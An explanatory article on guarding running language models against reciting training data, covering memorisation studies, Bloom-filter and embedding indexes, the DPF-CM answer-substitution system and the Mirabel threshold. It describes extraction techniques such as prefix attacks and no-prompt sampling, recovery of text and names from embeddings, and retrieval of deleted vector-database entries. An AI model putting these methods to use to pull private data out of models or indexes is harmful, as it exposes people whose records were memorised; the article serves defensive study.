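# Inference-time defences against training-data leakage from language models, and their cost in accuracy

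## What training-data leakage is and where a running model can be guarded

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous quantity of writing, much of it from the web, by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts well what comes next. Most of what the trained model writes is new, but occasionally its output contains a passage from the training data, word for word or nearly so. This is called training-data leakage. The passage may be part of an encyclopaedia article, a block of somebody's code or, in bad cases, a private person's telephone number.

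Developers can try to prevent leakage while they train a model, or they can put checks around the finished one. Such a check typically compares what users ask, or what the model answers, with text that should not be revealed, and then blocks, rewrites or replaces the answer. Engineers call this an inference-time defence because inference means running a model rather than training it.

### How a model comes to recite a passage

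A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. From the text so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule then picks one of them, the software appends it to the text, and the cycle starts again. Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest token. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, often from a shortlist of the forty or so likeliest. The probability that a prompt p leads to a particular continuation y₁, y₂, y₃ is therefore a product:

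q(y₁y₂y₃ | p) = q(y₁ | p) × q(y₂ | p, y₁) × q(y₃ | p, y₁, y₂),

and so on for longer ones.

Recitation follows from this arithmetic. In ordinary prose, several words could come next at most points, so any one long continuation is very unlikely. If each token has a probability of one half, a given run of fifty tokens comes out about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. Training on a passage, especially on many copies of it, pushes the probabilities along that passage towards one. At 0.99 per token, the same fifty tokens come out whole about 60% of the time. The model does not look up a stored copy, and nothing in its output marks where the recitation began, so detecting the passage usually requires something outside the model to compare it with.

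*Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024) reports a finding by Kandpal and colleagues that a sequence appearing ten times in the training data is generated roughly a thousand times as often as one appearing once. Larger models also reproduce more of their training data, as do models prompted with a longer piece of the original text.

A model can leak a passage that it is unlikely to produce on any single attempt. A continuation with probability p appears at least once in n independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so a one-in-a-thousand passage is 95% likely to appear within three thousand attempts, and a test that asks each question once will understate the risk. The risk also depends on the decoding rule. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes work in which random sampling nearly doubled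 the risk of leakage compared with greedy decoding.

### Memorisation, copying and coincidence

Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce particular training text, as opposed to general knowledge learned from it. For example, a model has memorised the poem that opens "Twinkle, twinkle, little star" if it can supply the lines that follow, whereas knowing that Jane Taylor wrote it is general knowledge. Verbatim copying is output that matches training text character for character over some minimum length, as when an answer contains "Up above the world so high". Approximate copying is output that differs slightly from the training text but that any reader would still call a copy, such as "Up above our world, so high".

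The threshold for approximate copying is a matter of judgement. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many short word sequences two texts share. They counted a continuation as memorised if it scored above 0.75, a threshold they chose by reading examples. This method found up to twice as much memorised text as exact matching, but they warned that it probably counts some text that a human reader would not consider memorised and misses some that a human reader would.

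Exact matching has its own weakness because short matches can happen by chance. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. They tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 comparable passages that postdate it. Given fifty tokens of each passage, the model produced the exact next ten tokens for 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the later ones, which it cannot have memorised. So about a quarter of the apparent memorisation rate was due to predictable text. When the match had to be fifty tokens long, the model reproduced 0.74% of the training passages and only one later passage, which on inspection turned out not to be new text.

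The same researchers distinguish what a model has memorised from what anyone could realistically extract. To estimate how much Llama 3.1 70B had memorised of *The Da Vinci Code*, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the book's passages with those it gave to passages from a newer book by the same author. By this measure, the model had memorised 68.5% of the novel. Only 12.3% would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts, and some of the rest would take longer than the age of the universe. The smaller figure is the relevant one for a defence that checks outputs, at least against the prompting method the researchers used.

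### Personal data, books and code

What counts as a match depends on what is at stake. For personal data, the wording hardly matters. Satvaty and colleagues imagine a training sentence that gives a man's phone number, and an output in which somebody recalls calling him and, later in the sentence, keys in the number. The sentences share almost no phrasing, but the leak is complete because the output ties the number to the man. Similarity scores can also make the opposite error and count a near miss as a match. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, point out that a phone number or postcode has one right value, whereas a piece of general knowledge has many valid phrasings. A postcode with two wrong characters is usually just a different postcode. A sensible test for personal data therefore checks whether the output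 links the right value to the right person.

A guard against reproducing copyrighted prose needs to consider the length of a match and catch copies with small changes in wording. A famous sentence from a novel is harmless in most settings, but a full page is not, even with a few words swapped. Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023) note in *SoK* that translations, borrowed characters and retellings in a new setting may also infringe. No comparison of strings can detect this non-literal copying.

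Exact matching is a poor test for leaked code. It misses real copies because a programmer can rename every variable in a function without changing its behaviour. It also flags setup lines that nobody meaningfully owns, which thousands of programmers write because a software library requires them. A useful test for copied code has to ignore names and boilerplate. Whether a copy is a problem often depends on the original's licence.

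### How often models leak

The broadest measurement of leakage in ordinary use is *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave eleven chat models from that year 3,696 innocuous prompts, such as requests for a travel post, a tutorial or a film review. Because the models' makers keep their training data private, the researchers searched for the answers in a ten-terabyte snapshot of the web, so their figures are a lower bound. Depending on the model, about 7% to 15% of the output consisted of strings of at least fifty characters that also appeared in the snapshot, while the median for human writers on matching tasks was zero. For encyclopaedia articles, the models' average was over 27%.

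Some of the fifty-character matches are stock phrases that anyone might write. Longer matches are better evidence of memorisation, but they are rare. About 2.5% of answers contained a match of a hundred characters, and about 0.01% contained one of a thousand. One answer reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes. Six of the nine longest strings examined contained code, although none of the prompts set a programming task.

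Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, tested three open models whose training data can be searched in full: Comma, its partly Danish successor DFM Decoder, and the larger OLMo 3 32B. They compared what a model leaks under deliberate probing with what it leaks when nobody is trying to extract anything, which they call propensity. Each model produced 10,000 outputs of up to 256 tokens in each of five settings, and the researchers searched these outputs for spans of at least fifty tokens that appeared verbatim in the training data.

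| Setting | What the model receives | Outputs with a training span of 50+ tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| Specific | An unseen sentence close to the training topics | 1.4–2.8% |
| Prefix attack | The opening of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| Minimal cue | One common word | 3.3–10.9% |
| No prompt | Only the marker that starts a document | 1.9–41.4% |

Models rarely copied long passages when prompted with natural sentences, but did so several times as often under deliberate probing. The surprising 41.4% in the bottom row comes from OLMo 3. Most of that text was mundane. Of 100 matched outputs that OLMo 3 produced without a prompt, 72 were coding exercises or code, and about half of Comma's were licences and code. But not all of it was boilerplate. Comma reproduced passages that occur only once in its training data in 6.6% of outputs without a prompt,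 compared with 5.1% under the prefix attack.

Counting prompts instead of outputs, with ten attempts per prompt, raised the rates to 3.3–7.2% for generic sentences and 21.1–35.9% for the prefix attack. Under that attack, only 1.0–2.2% of outputs continued the document whose opening the model had received. Most of the long matches came from other documents, so a guard that uses the prompt to predict which passage might leak, and checks only for that passage, would miss them.

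All three are base models, which lack the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and that training could raise or lower the rates. The study also left out an obvious type of request, one that names a title or an author without quoting. Its percentages and those of Aerni and colleagues measure different things, but in both studies long verbatim copying appeared in at most a few per cent of answers to ordinary requests, which is still a great many answers for a popular service.

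### Why training does not settle the matter

Removing duplicates from the training data cut recitation roughly tenfold in one experiment that Satvaty and colleagues cite, but a model can still memorise a passage that appears once. Differential privacy goes further by capping each example's influence and adding random noise during training, which limits how far any single example can shift the weights. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) trained a small Google model this way and detected no memorisation, but it scored 11% on a trivia benchmark where an ordinary model of the same size scored 40%. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) argues that this protection is stronger than a hosted model needs, because it guards against someone who holds the weights, while a hosted model exposes only its outputs. Unlearning, which adjusts a finished model so that it forgets chosen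 data, often hides the data more than it erases it. Hu and colleagues recovered up to 97% of supposedly forgotten postcodes by inspecting one model's internal scores.

### Four places to put a guard

The earliest place to act is the prompt. Before the model runs, software can compare the request with a protected list, the set of training passages that the operator has decided to keep out of answers. If the two are too close, the operator can refuse, reword the request, or return a prepared answer instead of the model's own (substitution). The check takes little compute because it doesn't require running the model. However, it misses leaks that occur without a suspicious request, and the OLMo 3 figures show that such leaks exist. A milder measure is to instruct the model in the prompt to be original. When Aerni and colleagues tried this, the share of copied text from the Llama 3.1 models fell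 from about 16% to about 6%, but some answers still contained copied strings of 600 to 700 characters.

A defence can also act inside the model while it computes. One approach, steering, shifts the network's internal activity away from patterns that accompany recitation of training data. Another runs a second model and combines the two models' scores before the decoding rule picks a token. Hu and colleagues describe a version in which the second model is trained to memorise the unwanted text. Subtracting a multiple of its scores from the main model's scores makes that text less likely.

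A model can also be guarded as it generates each token. Software can check whether the proposed token would complete an n-gram (a run of n consecutive tokens) on a protected list and, if so, reject it and choose another. Ippolito and colleagues built such a filter. It is guaranteed to prevent verbatim copying of n or more consecutive tokens of protected text, but it doesn't stop copies with altered spelling or punctuation.

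The last place to guard a running model is the finished answer. The software can check the whole text at this point, which helps it detect approximate copying, and it can edit the answer, withhold it or run the model again. The user has to wait for the check, because text already shown on the screen can't be taken back. Ippolito and colleagues observe that running the model again fails in the worst cases, because if the memorised passage is likely enough, every new attempt returns it. The remaining option is abstention, which means declining to answer.

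None of these guards removes anything from the weights. Hartmann and colleagues accept that output filters may be effective where users can reach a model only through a service. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without the guard.

Evaluating any such method means measuring how much leakage it removes and how much it reduces answer quality. Average leakage is a poor measure because the longest copies can survive while the mean falls, as the originality instruction shows. Answer quality suffers partly from false positives, which are harmless prompts or answers that the defence treats as protected, and partly because some answers that pass the check are worse than they were before it. Both leakage and answer quality depend heavily on the match threshold, the similarity or length above which a text counts as protected. The Wikipedia experiment gives a sense of how much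 this choice matters. A filter that reacts to any ten matching tokens will interfere with sentences the model would have written anyway, while one that waits for fifty will let through copies of up to 49 tokens.

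## Choosing what to protect and indexing it

A guard that compares text with a protected list can catch only what is on the list, so the operator first chooses the entries. The operator then has to store them in an index that software can search fast enough to keep up with a model that generates many tokens a second.

### What goes on the list

The most cautious rule is to protect all the training text. Most operators can't follow it, because they run a model whose developer keeps the training data private. The rule also protects harmless text, such as film titles, as strictly as patient records. Ippolito and colleagues indexed ten-token runs from the Pile, an 800-gigabyte public text collection, and kept only those that occurred at least ten times. Even that reduced index flagged part of a *Lord of the Rings* film title and the words "in New York City. He was a member of". One remedy they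 propose is to leave out entire sources that a model may freely quote, such as Wikipedia or legal documents.

Protecting only repeated passages shortens the list and focuses it on the text that models recite most readily. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) reports heavy duplication among the sequences that models memorised from a collection of chatbot conversations and from the emails of the energy company Enron. *Apertus* (2025), a report on an open multilingual model, describes a test with 10,672 sequences from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books. The model closely reproduced 22 of them, all from much-repeated classics such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible, which do not need protection. Frequency indicates how likely a passage is to leak but not how much harm the leak would do, and a frequency rule leaves out a private record that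 appears only once. The tests of Comma showed that models do recite passages that appear only once.

It is unclear whether rare text is generally safer. In *Memory Dial* (2026), a model memorised frequent sequences more easily than rare ones, but the gap existed before the experimenters strengthened memorisation, so part of it probably exists only because common text is easier to predict. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) tries to separate memorisation from predictability and finds that the training documents with the rarest words are typically the most memorised. Of the 20 most memorised sequences, 17 contained non-English text, such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew.

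Counting repeats also takes care, because copies are often not identical. *Merlin* (2026) cites a study in which near-copies added to memorisation at about 0.8 times the rate of exact ones, so a count of exact copies understates the risk. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* counts some near-copies too. It splits each passage into overlapping runs of five tokens and treats two passages as copies if they share at least 80% of their combined distinct runs. Replacing one token in the middle of a fifty-token passage changes five of its 46 runs, which leaves 41 shared runs out of 51, just over 80%. Replacing two tokens far apart leaves 36 out of 56, or 64%, so the count misses the copy.

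Alternatively, the operator can test the model and list what it reproduces. *DPF-CM* (2025) did this for a Chinese medical model with 100,000 training samples and found 1,812 to protect. Such a list is short and contains little harmless text, particularly if the operator leaves out passages that the model could have guessed. Cooper and colleagues use their comparison with unseen text to exclude these, keeping a candidate only if the model gives it a higher probability than it gives nearly all the unseen passages. With 5,000 unseen passages and a tolerated error rate of 1%, a candidate's probability has to exceed the 50th-highest of theirs. The error rate applies to each candidate separately, so a search through 100,000 passages, none of them memorised, could still list about a thousand.

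Testing misses memorised passages that the tester's prompts don't elicit. Cooper and colleagues stress that failing to extract a passage is no evidence that the model hasn't memorised it, since another prompt or decoding rule might succeed. The list also applies only to the version of the model that was tested, so any further training means testing again.

Finally, the operator can withhold passages when their owners ask. A publisher may do so on copyright grounds, and Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Unlike frequency or testing, requests identify text that somebody cares about. But they miss everyone who doesn't know that a model has memorised their data, and few people can find out. A list of requests is short, so an operator can add it to any of the others with almost no overhead.

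### Exact matching with a Bloom filter

For exact matching, Ippolito and colleagues used a Bloom filter, a compact structure that tests whether an item belongs to a set without storing the items. It consists of m bits, all initially 0, and k hash functions. A hash function is a fixed calculation that turns text into a random-looking number, here a position among the m bits.

To add an n-gram, the software runs it through all k functions and sets the bits at the resulting positions to 1. To check an n-gram, it computes the positions in the same way. If any of those bits is 0, the n-gram is certainly not in the filter, because adding it would have set that bit. If all of them are 1, the n-gram is probably in the filter, but other entries may together have set those bits, which would make the match a false alarm.

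The false-alarm rate follows from counting bits. Let n be the number of entries (a different n from the one in "n-gram"). Adding them all sets a randomly chosen bit kn times, so the chance that a particular bit is still 0 is (1 − 1/m)^(kn), which is very close to e^(−kn/m). A new item causes a false alarm only if all k of its bits are already 1:

p ≈ (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

For a given filter size m and number of entries n, the false-alarm rate p is lowest when the number of hash functions k is about 0.69 × m/n, which sets roughly half the bits to 1. The filter then needs m/n = −ln p / (ln 2)² bits per entry. A 1% false-alarm rate takes about 9.6 bits per entry and seven hash functions, so a billion n-grams need 1.2 gigabytes, which fits in a phone's memory. Ippolito and colleagues' filter took 1.6 gigabytes, and they estimated that one holding every ten-token run in the Pile, repeated or not,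 would take 40.5 gigabytes. Lookups are also fast, with one processor core making 10,000 in about 50 milliseconds.

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a guard that checks every token of a 500-token answer will raise about five false alarms per answer. Each tenfold reduction in the rate takes another 4.8 bits per entry. For a billion entries, one such reduction takes 0.6 gigabytes and lowers the expected number to one false alarm in every two answers, which is usually worth the extra memory.

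Ippolito and colleagues chose n-grams of ten tokens, but ten tokens cover less text in some languages than in others. They tested GPT-Neo, whose vocabulary came from English, so it splits words in other languages into many tokens. In a benchmark that asks for facts written out as sentences, their filter flagged text in 27% of the correct English answers and 99.6% of the correct Russian ones.

Exact matching can't detect paraphrases because hash functions assign unrelated positions to runs that differ by even one character. If a model changes every tenth token, its output contains no ten-token run from the original and passes the filter, although nine-tenths of the text is the same.

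### Matching by meaning

To catch rewording, an operator needs an index in which similar texts lie close together. Such an index can be built from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network computes from a text, and the network is trained to give texts with similar meanings nearby vectors. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) explains that older search methods counted shared words and did badly when a question and a document put the same idea differently.

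The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For vectors a and b, it is

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|a| × |b|),

where |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so their similarity is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96. A guard computes the embedding of a prompt or an answer, looks up the most similar entry on the list, and treats the text as protected if the similarity exceeds the match threshold.

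Vectors take far more space than hashed n-grams. Qwen2.5-7B, the model on which the *DPF-CM* system is built, has an internal width of 3,584 numbers (*Reviser*, 2026). At four bytes per number, one entry takes about 14 kilobytes. Dedicated embedding models produce smaller vectors. The three tested in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) produce between 768 and 1,536 numbers.

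| Index | One entry | A billion entries |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom filter, 1% false alarms | 9.6 bits | 1.2 GB |
| Bloom filter, 0.1% false alarms | 14.4 bits | 1.8 GB |
| Vectors of 768 numbers | 3 KB | 3 TB |
| Vectors of 1,536 numbers | 6 KB | 6 TB |
| Vectors of 3,584 numbers | 14 KB | 14 TB |

The table exaggerates the gap somewhat, because one vector can represent a whole passage, while a Bloom filter needs an entry for every run of tokens in it. A hundred-token passage contains 91 ten-token runs, which take about 110 bytes in the filter. The largest vector still takes about 130 times as much space. Storage is a serious problem only when the list of protected text is very long. *DPF-CM* names storage as a limitation of its method, but the vectors for its 1,812 protected samples would fit in 26 megabytes.

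Search is harder than storage. Comparing a query with a billion vectors of 3,584 numbers takes about 3.6 trillion multiplications, so a vector database, which is built for such lookups, avoids most of them. The common method links each vector to some of its near neighbours. The search starts somewhere in this network and moves from link to link towards the query until it finds nothing closer, so it can end at a good match and miss a better one. Culatana and Li (2026), in *Beyond Output Filtering*, measured how often this happens in Faiss, a widely used open-source search library. Even freshly rebuilt indexes could be relied on to return only about 97% of the true ten nearest entries. A web search can tolerate such misses, but a guard that misses a protected passage may let it leak.

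Even a perfect similarity search would not provide a guarantee, because the similarity scores are learned and can be wrong. A close paraphrase can fall just below the threshold, while two patients' records with the same diagnosis and different names can score as nearly identical. A Bloom filter detects only exact copies, but it does so for every entry. An operator who wants protection against exact copies and some protection against paraphrase needs both indexes.

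### The index as a sensitive copy

Anyone who steals a protected list gets the text the operator most wanted to keep private, already separated from the rest. *DPF-CM* stores vectors instead of passages mainly for this reason. Work from 2026 suggests that vectors protect the text less well than this design assumes.

Elaasar and Lopes tried to reconstruct texts of 60 to 80 characters from their embeddings alone. With one OpenAI embedding model, they recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts and 14.4% of Wikipedia passages exactly, apart from capitals and spacing. The prompts were questions about health topics, not patient records, and stock opening phrases may have made them easier to guess. The study had no control to measure how much could be guessed without the embeddings. Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) included such a control in *Ghost Vectors*. They recovered the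 correct surname from the embeddings of 49.9% of 1,000 synthetic patient records, but never when they replaced the embeddings with random numbers.

Reconstructions of longer texts lose most of the wording but can still reveal names. From 98 Wikipedia biographies of living people, Chakraborttii and colleagues recovered 25.5% of personal names, although the reconstructions had an average ROUGE-L of only 0.185 (a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words two texts share in order). On real intensive-care notes, their method scored only 0.005 until they tuned it on medical text, after which it scored 0.232 on the notes they retained. Neither study tried vectors taken from inside a chat model, so the *DPF-CM* index may be harder to reverse, but an operator would be unwise to rely on that.

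Disguising the vectors makes search less accurate. Chakraborttii and colleagues added random noise, and the smallest amount they tried cut the share of true neighbours that a search found to 56%. Feng and colleagues replace each document's vector with vectors of questions that the document would answer. This preserves most of the search quality, but an attacker could still recover about 27% of the documents' words on average, and about 34% if they knew how the defence worked.

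Deleting an entry often leaves it on the disk. Databases of this kind usually just mark an entry as deleted, because removing it would break the network of links. Chakraborttii and colleagues deleted 500 of 5,000 entries from ChromaDB, a popular vector database. The database no longer returned them, but the researchers extracted all 500 from its files, practically unchanged. Culatana and Li found that Faiss still compared queries with deleted entries during the search, although it never returned them. An operator would therefore be wrong to tell someone that the system no longer processes their data. Rebuilding the index from the remaining entries removes the deleted ones from the live system but not from old backups. Chakraborttii and colleagues instead encrypt the deleted vectors and destroy the key, which reduced recovery to zero in their tests. This works only if the key is unrecoverable,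 and they note that an ordinary database deletion can leave it readable on the disk.

*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) shows that an attacker without access to the list of protected texts can still learn whether a particular text was in the training data, because the filter blocks that text and lets other text through. If the list holds only sensitive passages, a block also reveals that somebody considered the passage sensitive.

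If the operator removes a person's entry from the index to meet an erasure request, the guard stops protecting it, but the model's weights still contain whatever they memorised. The operator therefore has to keep some trace of the data to withhold it. A Bloom filter is probably the least revealing trace because it holds no text, although anyone with a copy can test guesses against it. The operator can't delete a single entry from it, because other entries may rely on the same bits, and so has to keep the text of the remaining entries somewhere to rebuild the filter.

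## Matching prompts in a vector database and substituting the answer

A vector database can find the protected passage closest to a user's prompt and score how close it is. When the score is high, the system could refuse to answer, but refusals annoy people with harmless questions and show anyone probing the system that they have found something. Researchers at Ant Group, the Chinese company that runs the payment service Alipay, substitute the answer instead. Their Privacy Preserving Vector Database is part of *DPF-CM*, a project that trained a medical chatbot for Chinese speakers. When a prompt comes too close to a training sample that the chatbot has memorised, the system replaces the chatbot's answer with one prepared in advance with the help of a general-purpose model.

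### Building the database in four steps

The first step is a memory search. The researchers split a training sample into two parts, prompt the model with the first, and use ROUGE-L to compare its output with the second. They treat the sample as memorised if the score exceeds 0.85, which requires a nearly word-for-word match. For example, if a doctor's answer reads "take two tablets after meals for five days" and the model writes "take two tablets before meals for five days", seven of the eight words match in order. The score is 7/8, or 0.875, so the sample narrowly counts as memorised.

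The researchers took 100,000 samples from the data they had used to fine-tune the model (example conversations that turn a text predictor into a chatbot) and from a related set of better and worse answers. They prompted the model with the questions and compared its output with the answers. The model reproduced 1,812 answers, or 1.81%, with a score above 0.85. But the fine-tuning data contained about 298,000 samples, so the search left out roughly two-thirds of them. If those leak at the same rate, the database is missing about 3,600 more memorised samples. The search also left out about 4.3 billion tokens of medical books, articles and web text from an earlier training stage, and everything the underlying Qwen2.5-7B had already memorised.

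The second step builds a high-risk database. A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer turns the numbers for every token into new numbers, and the last layer's numbers determine the probabilities of the next token. The researchers run each memorised sample through the medical model and store the numbers from an intermediate layer, but not the text.

The third step builds a secure database with a harmless counterpart for each high-risk entry. The researchers give the question from each memorised sample to a general-purpose model, join that model's answer to the question, run the pair through the medical model and save the intermediate numbers again. The general model wasn't fine-tuned on the consultations, so it is unlikely to repeat the doctor's words. The procedure doesn't check this, and a check would be useful because many of the consultations come from public websites that the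 general model may also have trained on. The secure entry also keeps the patient's question unchanged, and the question often contains the most private details in a medical consultation.

The fourth step, match and replace, runs on every user request. The system uses cosine similarity to compare the intermediate numbers for the request with the entries in the high-risk database. If the similarity exceeds the match threshold, the system returns the corresponding secure entry. Otherwise the user receives the model's own answer. Comparing one vector of 3,584 numbers with 1,812 entries takes about 6.5 million multiplications, around a thousandth of the work of generating a single token with a model of this size.

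*DPF-CM* doesn't describe how the system turns a secure entry, which is stored as numbers, into a text answer. If each entry is a single vector that summarises a whole passage, most of the wording is lost. If each entry has one vector per token, the system could pass the vectors through the medical model's remaining layers, but this would produce that model's prediction of each next word, which would often differ from the general model's answer. At 300 tokens per sample, storing one vector per token would also increase the size of the 1,812 entries from 26 megabytes to about 7.8 gigabytes.

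An engineer could avoid the problem by saving each substitute answer as ordinary text beside its vector. This would expose little, because the substitute is not the text that the operator wants to hide. The saved text should not include the patient's question.

### How much leakage the substitution removes

The researchers put the same 1,812 questions to the protected chatbot, and the average ROUGE-L between its answers and the original ones was 0.58. The *DPF-CM* abstract reports a 27% reduction in privacy leakage. This figure appears to be the difference between two similarity scores, 0.85 − 0.58 = 0.27, written as a percentage, rather than the share of exposed records that became safe.

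That subtraction also uses 0.85 as the average score before the defence. Only samples that scored above 0.85 entered the database, so the true starting average was higher and the headline figure understates the average improvement. If the starting average was 0.95, for example, the score fell by 0.37, or 39%.

The average doesn't show how many records still leak. If every answer scored about 0.58, none would be a near-copy. But the average would also be 0.58 if 47% of the answers, about 850, still scored 0.9 and were nearly word for word, while the rest scored 0.3. The researchers don't report how many samples stayed above 0.85, which an operator would most want to know.

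A score as high as 0.58 may also have a harmless explanation. The researchers had used Qwen2.5-72B, a larger general-purpose model, to improve flawed answers in the training data. If they used the same model to write the substitutes, some substitutes would resemble the originals because one model had written or edited both. The operator could find out by comparing each substitute with its original before storing it, and could rewrite any that were too similar.

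The test was also about as easy as possible for the lookup, because the researchers reused the questions from which they had built the database. Real users paraphrase a question, quote half of it or raise it in the middle of a conversation, and each of these changes moves the embedding away from the stored one. The reported results include none of these cases, so they show that the defence can work on a known prompt but not how well it works on variations of that prompt.

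A prompt lookup also misses passages that appear in reply to an unrelated prompt. Most of the long copies that Barmina and colleagues found when they probed their models appeared this way. The memory search in DPF-CM misses such passages too, because it compares each output only with the second part of the same sample.

### What the quality tests support

To measure how the protection affected answer quality, the researchers compared the original chatbot with the protected one on three sets of medical questions. GPT-4 judged which answer was better or declared a tie. The researchers also ran an automatic comparison that favoured the answer more similar to a reference answer, based on the average of ROUGE-L and BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning.

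| Test set | Judged by | Original better | Tie | Protected better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn dialogue (CMtMedQA) | GPT-4 | 15.2% | 69.3% | 15.5% |
| Single questions (huatuo26M) | GPT-4 | 21.1% | 58.0% | 20.9% |
| Single questions (webMedQA) | GPT-4 | 25.5% | 49.0% | 25.1% |
| Multi-turn dialogue (CMtMedQA) | Similarity | 50.3% | 0.2% | 49.5% |
| Single questions (huatuo26M) | Similarity | 49.4% | 0.0% | 50.6% |
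| Single questions (webMedQA) | Similarity | 48.7% | 1.4% | 49.9% |

The two versions perform almost equally, and the researchers conclude that the defence has almost no effect on performance. That is probably true for ordinary questions, but the ties in the lower half of the table suggest that the test provides little evidence about substitution. When the lookup finds no match, the protected chatbot is the same model as the original, so the two would give identical answers and tie if both always chose the most likely token. But the similarity scores tied in at most 1.4% of cases, so the two versions gave different answers to nearly every question.

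The most likely reason is that the chatbot samples its words at random, so two runs of the same model differ. Comparing a model with itself would also produce an even split. The other possibility is that the defence altered nearly every answer, which would be odd for a database of 1,812 entries. The researchers don't report how many answers in these tests were substitutes, and if there were hardly any, the tests mostly compared the undefended model with itself.

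Even a few very bad substitutes would have gone unnoticed in the totals. On the 1,000-item multi-turn test set, the original won about 152 and the protected version about 155. With 307 decided cases, chance alone typically shifts the gap between two identical systems by about 17, which is enough to hide ten wrong substitutions that all lost. An operator should have the replaced answers judged separately.

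Such a test matters because a wrong substitution can be worse than a refusal. Suppose the database contains a question about a fever in a three-year-old, and a parent asks about a three-week-old in nearly the same words. The embeddings are likely to be close, but a fever in a newborn needs urgent medical attention. A system that returned the stored answer would give the parent fluent advice meant for an older child. A refusal would at least make clear that the parent has to look elsewhere.

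### Setting the match threshold

How often such mistakes occur depends on the match threshold. *DPF-CM* gives no cosine threshold for the lookup and no false-positive rate. An appendix on training settings mentions a "similarity threshold" of 0.8 but doesn't connect it to the lookup. The 0.85 in the memory search measures overlap between two answers, so an operator can't reuse it for embeddings.

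The best evidence on false positives comes from a system that protects a document store rather than training data. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents for those closest to the user's question and adds them to the prompt for the model to answer from. An outsider may try to find out whether a private collection contains a particular document, such as someone's medical record. Choi, Park and colleagues (2025) found in *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks* that questions designed for this purpose tend to be extremely similar to one document and not to any other. Their defence, Mirabel, looks for that pattern and hides the matching document.

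A fixed threshold would work badly because some questions are fairly similar to everything in a collection and others to nothing. Mirabel therefore computes a threshold for each question. It measures the question's similarity to all n documents, sets the highest score aside, and takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the rest. If these scores behave like independent draws from a bell curve, statistical theory predicts how high the largest of n draws should be. The largest value follows approximately a Gumbel distribution, which engineers also use to estimate extreme floods. The threshold is

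τ = μ + σ√(2 ln n) + cσ / √(2 ln n), where c = −ln(−ln(1 − ρ)).

The first two terms estimate the best score expected by chance. The third adds a margin that depends on ρ, the false-alarm rate the operator will accept. Choi and colleagues set ρ to 0.05, which makes c about 2.97. For a collection of 2,500 documents, the threshold is then μ + 4.71σ. With a mean similarity of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the system would flag a question whose best match scored above about 0.54. A collection of 20,000 documents raises the threshold only slightly, to about 0.56, because the threshold depends on the logarithm of n.

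When a question exceeds the threshold, Mirabel removes the closest document from the results and lets the model answer from the next best ones. An outsider then gets the kind of reply the system would give if the document weren't in the collection. Choi and colleagues prefer this to a refusal because refusals can reveal what the filter reacts to. Substituting a fixed answer shares this advantage to some extent, but if several differently worded questions all produce identical answers, the person asking can guess that the reply was stored.

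The effect on ordinary answers looked small. Choi and colleagues tested a system that retrieved five passages from a sample of Wikipedia, using 200 questions from each of two general-knowledge sets, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The share of replies containing the correct answer fell from 27.2% to 25.3% on Natural Questions and from 73.0% to 70.0% on TriviaQA. The share of searches that retrieved a passage containing the answer fell more, from 22.2% to 17.2% and from 57.5% to 51.5%. The model often answered correctly without the hidden passage, probably because Wikipedia repeats many facts and the model already knew some of them. Neither repetition nor prior knowledge would help much if the hidden document were the only record of a patient's allergy.

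Choi and colleagues tested Mirabel on a mix of ordinary questions and an equal number of probing ones, and on two collections it raised far more false alarms than intended. Their accuracy figures imply that it flagged about 25% of the ordinary questions about NFCorpus, a collection of nutrition research, and about 26% of those about SCIDOCS, a collection of scientific papers. The intended rate was 5%. Mirabel flagged none of the ordinary questions about a collection of COVID-19 research, but there were only 50 of them.

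*Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) later retested Mirabel on the same three collections and reported far worse results. Mirabel flagged 59.6% of ordinary questions on NFCorpus, 88.1% on SCIDOCS and 51.8% on the COVID-19 collection. The gap between the studies may come from different embedding models or different sets of questions. Both sets of results point to the same flaw in the threshold, which assumes that an ordinary question has no particular connection to any one document. People who search a specialist collection often ask about something that a single document covers, and a working search will place their questions close to that document.

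A general chatbot that protects a short list of passages should produce fewer false positives, since most of its users ask about something else. If a medical chatbot protects medical consultations, nearly every question it receives will resemble some entry in its database. Its operator should expect many false positives unless the match threshold is high, and a high threshold lets paraphrased prompts through.

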